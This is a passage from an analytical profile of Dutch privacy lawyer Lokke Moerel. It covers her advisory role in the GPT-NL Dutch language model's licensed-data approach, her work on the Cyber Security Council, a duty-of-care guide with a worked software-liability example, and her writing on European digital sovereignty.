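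The GDPR contains parts of such a duty. It requires organisations to demonstrate that they comply, restricts decisions based solely on automated processing and gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic involved. In February 2025 the Court of Justice clarified that right in a case about an Austrian who was refused a mobile phone contract because of an automated credit check. The company had to explain in understandable terms how it had used the person's data, and providing a formula was not enough. As in the 2016 paper, the organisation has to do most of the work, but the person affected still has to ask for the explanation, and most people probably will not.

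### GPT-NL: choosing the training data

Moerel's most practical work on AI is for GPT-NL. TNO, the academic IT cooperative SURF and the Netherlands Forensic Institute announced this Dutch language model in November 2023 in TNO's *The Netherlands starts realisation GPT-NL, its own open AI-language model* (2023). The economics ministry provided €13.5 million. The team wanted to train the model from scratch because adapting an existing one would have meant relying on training data that others had chosen.

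Developers usually copy much of their text from the web. EU copyright law allows automated analysis of lawfully accessible works unless the owner has reserved that right, but lawyers dispute how far the exception covers generative AI. The GPT-NL team took a safer and slower route. In *GPT-NL*, Blok and de Graaf contrasted the project with models built on scraped collections such as Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages. According to Lensink (2024), the project's product manager, the team planned to use only data it had the right to use, half in Dutch and half in English, with private information removed.

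The team therefore had to persuade owners to contribute. In July 2025 it announced an agreement with dozens of news companies, which the TNO researcher Selmar Smit called the project's biggest milestone so far (Vels, 2025, *Founder GPT-NL*). The publishers receive payment for their archives. They had worried that users could extract their articles from the finished model, so the team added technical measures against this. According to the project, no other AI initiative had reached such an agreement with all the publishers in a country.

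According to TNO's *De ontwikkeling van GPT-NL* (2026), contributors were originally to be free to join and leave at any time, but the team could not retrain the model whenever one left. Now, if a contributor withdraws, either the team takes measures to keep its content out of the model's answers or the contributor continues to receive payment until a new version appears. The same public rules apply to every licence. Contributors can also join a Content Board, which gives them a continuing role in the project.

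The use of other sources was harder to settle. In December 2025 a working group of UKB (2025), the partnership of Dutch university libraries and the national library, was still advising on conditions for using student theses, dissertations and articles that are free to read but not openly licensed. A library can store such a text without owning the copyright, so it cannot simply hand the text over for training.

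Personal data is a separate problem, because a newspaper's permission does not cover the people in its articles. The GDPR requires a legal ground for using their data, and nobody could ask all of them for consent. In *Gebruik generatieve AI-tools* (2023), the Landsadvocaat, the Dutch state's lawyers, concluded that a developer could rely on legitimate interest to train on personal data under certain conditions. The European Data Protection Board reached a similar conclusion in December 2024, using the three steps that Moerel and Prins had wanted to apply to all uses of personal data. Removing private details before training helps with the second and third steps, although automatic filters miss some and a story without names can still identify somebody.

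These precautions justify calling GPT-NL unusually careful. The claim quoted in CIO Platform's *Dutch GPT‑NL is ready for use* (2026), that it is "the only language model that complies with the GDPR", goes beyond the evidence. The Dutch data protection authority, AP (2026), was still planning to publish its legal analysis of how the GDPR applies to developing generative AI. HSD Foundation's *GPT-NL Brings Generative AI to Dutch Municipalities* (2026) mentions that the model won the Dutch Privacy Award, but the award does not establish that the model complies with the GDPR.

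TNO supports the law firm's description of Moerel as lead adviser. It says GPT-NL could not have come about without her legal expertise, and thanks her and her colleague Marijn Storm for their help with the data. Computer Weekly's *Netherlands moves GPT-NL from lab to live* (2026) describes her contribution as advice on the "legal architecture", which would cover the licences and the arrangements between the public and private partners. The public accounts do not show which decisions were hers.

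### From trial to product

By February 2026 GPT-NL's main training was complete and five trials had begun. The interior ministry paid for three of them: a chatbot that nearly thirty municipalities use, a tool that helps civil servants write clear letters, and an assistant for finding government information. The Forensic Institute is adapting the model to sort evidence, and TNO is testing it for confidential work. It is hard to judge demand in the open market from these trials, since TNO and the institute helped build the model and the other customer is a ministry.

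The team reported that GPT-NL summarised texts better than older models such as GPT-3. That is respectable for about 25 people on a small budget, but GPT-3 dates from 2020, and the sensible comparison is with models that organisations could run on their own computers today. Some of the trials compare GPT-NL with the commercial model already in use, and their results will be more informative. TNO planned a wider release with paid professional licences for the second half of 2026 and was working on a hosted version.

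The careful approach to copyright has made the model less open. TNO announced an "open language model" in 2023, but Computer Weekly reported in 2026 that the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, were available only on request and for a fee that helps cover the running costs. The team planned to publish its public data in full but only descriptions of the copyrighted material. The copyright specialist Keller (2026) used the subtitle of a June 2026 post, *GPT-NL respects copyright*, to ask who benefits from the arrangement. Publishers clearly benefit, more than researchers who hoped for a model they could freely inspect and adapt.

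Moerel's comments on GPT-NL show how her emphasis has changed since 2014, when she was trying to improve the GDPR before it became law. In her interview for TNO's 2026 report, she said that Europe must also build technology itself, because if it only makes rules for other people's technology, it will always lag behind and have no bargaining position. She was speaking of European regulation in general and did not single out the EU's AI Act, the 2024 law that, among other things, requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data and have a policy for respecting copyright.

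She also acknowledged the project's limits, comparing it to a start-up and saying that the Dutch are good at experimenting but reluctant to pay for the next step. She hoped that in the coming year GPT-NL would be available as an online service from a European-controlled cloud, so that some of the money now going to foreign AI and cloud companies would stay in Europe.

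## Advice on cyber security and digital sovereignty

Moerel had advised the Dutch government on digital risks for years before GPT-NL. She joined the Cyber Security Council (Cyber Security Raad) in March 2015, and it still lists her as a member for the scientific sector.

### How the Council works

The justice minister installed the Council in 2011 to advise the cabinet on carrying out the national cyber security strategy. Of its eighteen members, seven come from the private sector, seven from the public sector and four from science (Cyber Security Raad, 2024).

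Private-sector members usually sit on behalf of an association. In January 2016 the chief executive of the telecom company KPN represented the employers' confederation and shared the chair with Dick Schoof, then the national coordinator for security and counterterrorism. The head of the intelligence service AIVD was also a member. The minister appoints each scientist by a separate decision. Staatscourant (2024) names two professors appointed this way who joined in September 2023.

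The decree in Staatscourant (2012) sets a term of four years, which the minister can renew. For members in office at the time, an amendment in Staatscourant (2022) counts each renewal as four years, starting from the day they joined. This puts Moerel in her third term, which runs until March 2027. Such long service is not unusual. CIO Platform Nederland's *Matthijs Zwart and Dennis Broeders Join the Cyber Security Council* (2026) reported that Broeders succeeded Bibi van den Berg, another scientific member, who had served since September 2015.

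The Council decides on its own working methods, but the minister provides its secretariat, and seven members come from the government it advises. In an interview for the Cyber Security Raad's *CSR Magazine* (2016), Moerel said that members set aside their own roles and contribute their experience for the good of the whole country. This is probably easier for a professor than for a trade association's representative, although Moerel also has clients with an interest in the rules.

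The Council gives non-binding advice through letters, guides and meetings with ministers, and sometimes commissions research. In January 2026 the Cyber Security Raad (2026) wrote to Rianne Letschert, who was leading the talks on a new cabinet, that the Netherlands structurally invested too little in digital security. It asked the next cabinet for €690 million, in rising amounts, though the cabinet and parliament set the budget.

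### Lessons from American data breaches

Moerel told the magazine that she could contribute her experience of attacks on companies around the world, including how the FBI handles them. She drew on that experience in her article in the same issue. Dutch companies had just been required by law to start reporting data breaches, something American companies had been doing for years.

She began with "stepping stone" hacks, in which criminals steal data from one organisation to get into another. By her account, hackers used data from the American insurer Anthem to write convincing e-mails to civil servants and eventually stole the personnel files of 21.5 million people. She concluded that every organisation is worth hacking, even those that think they have nothing of interest.

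She also thought the American rules worked better. European law gave people a general right to have their data secured, but many companies neglected it. In the United States, a company that lost certain kinds of data had to tell the people affected, who then sued in large numbers. Companies invested in security to avoid this. The American rules took the same harm-based approach to security that she had recommended for big data, and she expected the GDPR to combine it with the general European right.

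Moerel gave no figures for her claim that American companies were often better protected, and the large breaches in her article were all American. But American companies had to disclose their breaches, so a longer list of known cases does not prove that their security was worse.

Moerel wanted companies to report a breach only if there was a serious chance of considerable harm to somebody, and did not think the loss of an e-mail address was enough. The GDPR comes close to this for telling the people affected, which it requires when the risk to them is high. Its threshold for reporting to the regulator is much lower, since companies must report a breach unless a risk is unlikely.

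After criminals stole 40 million card numbers from the American retailer Target, the US stock market regulator tightened its guidance, and company directors could no longer leave security to the head of IT. In the article, Moerel also advised boards to have outsiders test their systems and to rehearse a crisis, because a board that has never practised cannot coordinate its response to a real attack.

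She returned to this subject with Freddy Dezeure, the former head of the EU institutions' computer emergency team, with whom she runs the Tilburg course on cyber security and governance. *Cyberrisico's rapporteren aan raden van bestuur* (Dezeure, Webster and Moerel, 2022) sets out how boards should approach cyber risk and which measurements they should ask for. A companion document explains how heads of security can produce those measurements.

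### The guide to duties of care

A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions, and anyone who breaches it may have to pay for the damage. Lawyers were already applying the idea to cyber security when Moerel joined the Council. In April 2015, the Cyber Security Raad's *CSR Magazine* published an article on it by Eric Tjong Tjin Tai. Euro-CASE's *Duty of Care and Cybersecurity* (2015) compared such duties in the Netherlands, the United States, Brazil and the Czech Republic.

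The Cyber Security Raad's main publication on the subject is a guide for companies, *Ieder bedrijf heeft digitale zorgplichten* (2017) ("Every company has digital duties of care"). Pieter Wolters and Corjo Jansen of Radboud University wrote it for the Council, and Moerel chaired the committee that commented on their work. Project Theseus's profile of Moerel is correct but a little generous in describing her as chair of the commission responsible for drafting the guide. Her committee included the IT industry's trade association, an association of corporate IT users, the public prosecution service and the consumers' association. It was more balanced than her working group on binding corporate rules, which had no known consumer or employee members.

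According to the profile, the commission also produced a white paper, *Towards harmonised duties of care and diligence in cybersecurity* (2016), a thirty-page chapter in the volume for a European expert meeting. Moerel was probably not its author, because she already held her chair at Tilburg and the university's catalogue marks the chapter as published outside the university.

According to the profile, the white paper was the basis for discussions at a European conference on cyber security in 2016, in which she took part for the Dutch government. The official report, *Outcomes High-Level Meeting Cyber Security* (2016), instead describes a meeting of twenty experts on duties of care, which the Council organised the evening before the conference. Their conclusions were to go to the European Commission. The conference's own recommendations covered public-private cooperation, education and product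 standards, but not harmonised duties of care.

Wolters and Jansen based the guide on existing law, mainly the Dutch Civil Code and data protection law. They distinguished three situations, and one company can be in all of them:

| What the company does | Main duties | Owed mainly to |
|---|---|---|
| Handles personal data | Secure the data, keep no more than necessary and report leaks | The people whose data it holds |
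| Uses IT in its business | Know the risks, install security updates quickly and make agreements with suppliers | Customers and trading partners |
| Makes or sells products or services that contain IT | Make them safe enough for normal use, warn of weaknesses and provide updates for a certain period | Buyers, and other people whom a flaw could harm |

Their first example is a warehouse that packs and delivers magazines. Its director thinks cyber security is irrelevant because the company does nothing special with computers. But the company holds employees' details and subscribers' addresses. If a hack wipes out its stock records, the magazines arrive late and the publisher may claim damages.

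The duties are stricter towards consumers. Two companies are largely free to agree who pays if security fails, but a similar clause in standard terms for consumers is probably invalid. A contract also binds only the parties that signed it, so a maker of smart thermostats that sells them to an energy company still owes adequate security to the households that use them.

### An unpatched flaw

Suppose a software company sells a stock control program to a food wholesaler. A year later, a researcher tells the company about a flaw that lets outsiders take over any computer running the program. The company's managers do not fix the flaw or warn anyone. Two months later, criminals use it to lock the wholesaler's records. Food worth €50,000 spoils, and the wholesaler has to pay €30,000 to restaurants that received no deliveries.

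The restaurants can claim from the wholesaler even though it was itself a victim, because ransomware does not normally count as force majeure. The wholesaler then has €80,000 to recover from its supplier, and a court would have to settle several points:

1. **Did the supplier breach a duty?** Selling the program with a known flaw would have been a breach. Here the flaw came to light later, so the answer depends on the circumstances, including how long the program was meant to last. A business can reasonably expect updates for a program that is one year old. The supplier should at least have warned its customers, who could have taken the program offline.
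2. **Does the contract exclude liability?** Many software contracts do, and between companies this is usually valid. The exclusion fails if the supplier's management acted intentionally or with conscious recklessness. Managers who knew that outsiders could take over their customers' computers and kept quiet would have difficulty denying this.
3. **Did the wholesaler contribute to the damage?** If the supplier had issued an update and the wholesaler had left it uninstalled for a month, the wholesaler would have neglected its own duty. A Dutch court can then divide the damage. If it held the wholesaler responsible for a quarter, the supplier would pay €60,000.

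The second point matters most to the wholesaler, which recovers nothing if the exclusion holds. It would have done better to negotiate the clause before signing, as Wolters and Jansen advised, but a small customer of a large software company seldom has the bargaining power to do so.

The guide has checklists on passwords, malware, updates and what to do after an incident, so a commentary in Computable was unfair to say that it called for action without telling companies what to do. But the guide does not specify how many days a company has to install an update or for how many years a supplier must provide updates, and it could hardly have done so, because the law was vague.

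Corporate IT users were more positive. CIO Platform Nederland's *Every company has digital duties of care* welcomed the guide as a step towards a more balanced relationship with suppliers. The association had helped to produce the guide, and its members benefit when suppliers carry more of the risk. In a letter to parliament on a later report, a minister maintained, as the guide does, that suppliers could not bear the whole responsibility and that both parties to a contract had duties. The letter is published by Officiële bekendmakingen, the government's publication service.

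### Similar duties in EU law

EU law has since made many of these duties more precise. The NIS2 directive of 2022 requires medium-sized and large organisations in sectors such as energy, transport, health and food to manage their cyber risks, including those from suppliers. Their boards must approve and supervise the measures. A food wholesaler with fifty employees would normally fall under the directive and have to give the authorities a first warning of a serious incident within 24 hours.

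The Netherlands missed the October 2024 deadline for writing NIS2 into national law, and the government sent its bill, the *Cyberbeveiligingswet*, to parliament in 2025. The bill and the Council's guide both use the Dutch word *zorgplicht* for duty of care. Ministers can add rules for each sector, and a separate EU regulation sets out the details for digital companies, as ICTRecht's *NIS2 and the duty of care* explains.

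The Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 covers the supplier in the example. Manufacturers must consider security from the design stage and fix flaws once they find them, according to *Cybersecurity voor het mkb*, a Dutch book for small and medium-sized businesses. They must normally provide security updates for at least five years, which answers a question the guide had to leave open. Since September 2026 they have also had to report flaws that attackers are exploiting, but most other duties apply only from December 2027.

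Regulators enforce both laws, mainly with orders and fines, so neither gives the wholesaler an automatic right to its €80,000. The new Product Liability Directive provides for compensation and treats software as a product, but only individuals can claim under it. Compensation for damage between companies still depends largely on the contract and the Civil Code, as it did in 2017.

The guide's resemblance to these laws does not show that the Council influenced them. Wolters and Jansen were mostly restating existing law, and they cited an EU proposal that would make security updates part of what consumers can expect from digital products. That proposal became law in 2019. The European and Dutch rules had common origins, and many others were calling for stricter duties at the time.

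### Reflections on Digital Sovereignty

The guide covers what a company can do about its own systems and contracts, while Moerel's next major piece of advice concerned risks that no single company can control. She wrote it in 2020 with Paul Timmers, a former European Commission official, for Utrecht University's annual constitutional law conference, according to TU Wien's profile. The English version appeared in January 2021.

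Moerel and Timmers (2021) defined digital sovereignty broadly in *Reflections on Digital Sovereignty*. In slides for a February 2021 talk, Moerel (2021) described it as the ability to decide and act autonomously on the digital matters essential to the long-term future of the economy, society and democracy. She distinguished it from data sovereignty, which is control over where data is stored, how it is processed and who has access.

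A ministry that keeps its files in Amsterdam and holds the only encryption keys would have a good deal of control over its data. But if it can read and edit the files only with one American company's software, it still depends on that company's prices and on the American government's export rules. Binding corporate rules and standard contractual clauses cannot solve this problem, because they deal only with the data.

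Moerel and Timmers saw three kinds of pressure on Dutch sovereignty:

- The government and the operators of critical infrastructure increasingly depend on a few dominant foreign suppliers.
- Cyber threats are growing, including the theft of companies' knowledge, digital extortion and disinformation aimed at elections.
- Foreign powers make claims outside their own territory, for example by restricting exports of technology or demanding access to Europeans' data.

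They found that European law did too little to protect sovereignty in the three areas they tested: the plans for a European cloud, the first directive on network security, and the rules on electronic identification, which also affect DigiD, the Dutch login system for government services.

Moerel and Timmers's main legal argument is about how the EU treaties divide powers. The treaties make national security the responsibility of the member states, so the EU has only a limited mandate to protect their sovereignty. But a country the size of the Netherlands cannot build its own cloud industry or stand up to a large foreign power alone. If neither the member states nor the EU can act, sovereignty goes unprotected, and a rule meant to safeguard national security weakens it. Moerel and Timmers therefore proposed strengthening the EU's legal basis. The argument is persuasive for cloud services and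 electronic identification, but governments have good reason to be careful, because "national security" also covers their intelligence services.

They criticised Dutch ministries for working in isolation and said the government did not know enough about its digital dependencies to have a coherent policy. As a first step, they wanted a coordinator for digital affairs under the prime minister's office, with a budget and the power to carry out policy. The Netherlands got a state secretary for digitalisation in 2022, but in the interior ministry.

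### Cost and protectionism

The first objection is that independence is expensive. A ministry that leaves an American cloud has to adapt its software, retrain its staff and pay for two systems during the move. It may also end up less secure, since the large American suppliers spend more on security than most European competitors can afford. So reducing the first of Moerel and Timmers's three pressures can increase the second. *Understanding Digital Sovereignty in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, an essay in the Network Law Review, also treats the EU's digital autonomy as a matter of trade-offs.

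Protectionism is harder to rule out. A requirement to buy European helps European suppliers whether or not their products matter to security, so they have an incentive to call those products essential, and the broad term "digital sovereignty" makes that easy. *Digital Sovereignty* (2026), an overview by the Weizenbaum Institute, a German research institute, warns that politicians could use the term to justify nearly any digital policy, but does not dismiss the term as a buzzword.

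Moerel and Timmers's definition is a partial answer, because it covers only essential matters. A government could pay extra for independence in its login system and buy its office printers from the cheapest supplier. But the definition extends to the economy, society and democracy, and Moerel and Timmers wanted control over whole economic ecosystems. What counts as essential is therefore open to dispute, and someone has to decide it case by case.

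The Cyber Security Raad's list of guides, *Handreikingen*, includes an assessment framework for digital autonomy and cyber security, written mainly for policy officials. The framework is more modest than the coordinator with a budget that Moerel and Timmers proposed. Officials can use it within their own ministries, while a coordinator would take some decisions away from them. The framework is the Council's work, and Moerel's membership alone does not show that she helped write it.

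The Council has continued to raise the subject. When the justice minister, David van Weel, visited in November 2024, they discussed geopolitical tensions and risky dependencies, according to the Cyber Security Raad's *Nieuwsbrief* (2024). Moerel went further in her 2026 interview about GPT-NL and wanted Europe to build its own technology. She has long worked for an American law firm and has advised American internet companies, so this position probably does not serve all her clients.
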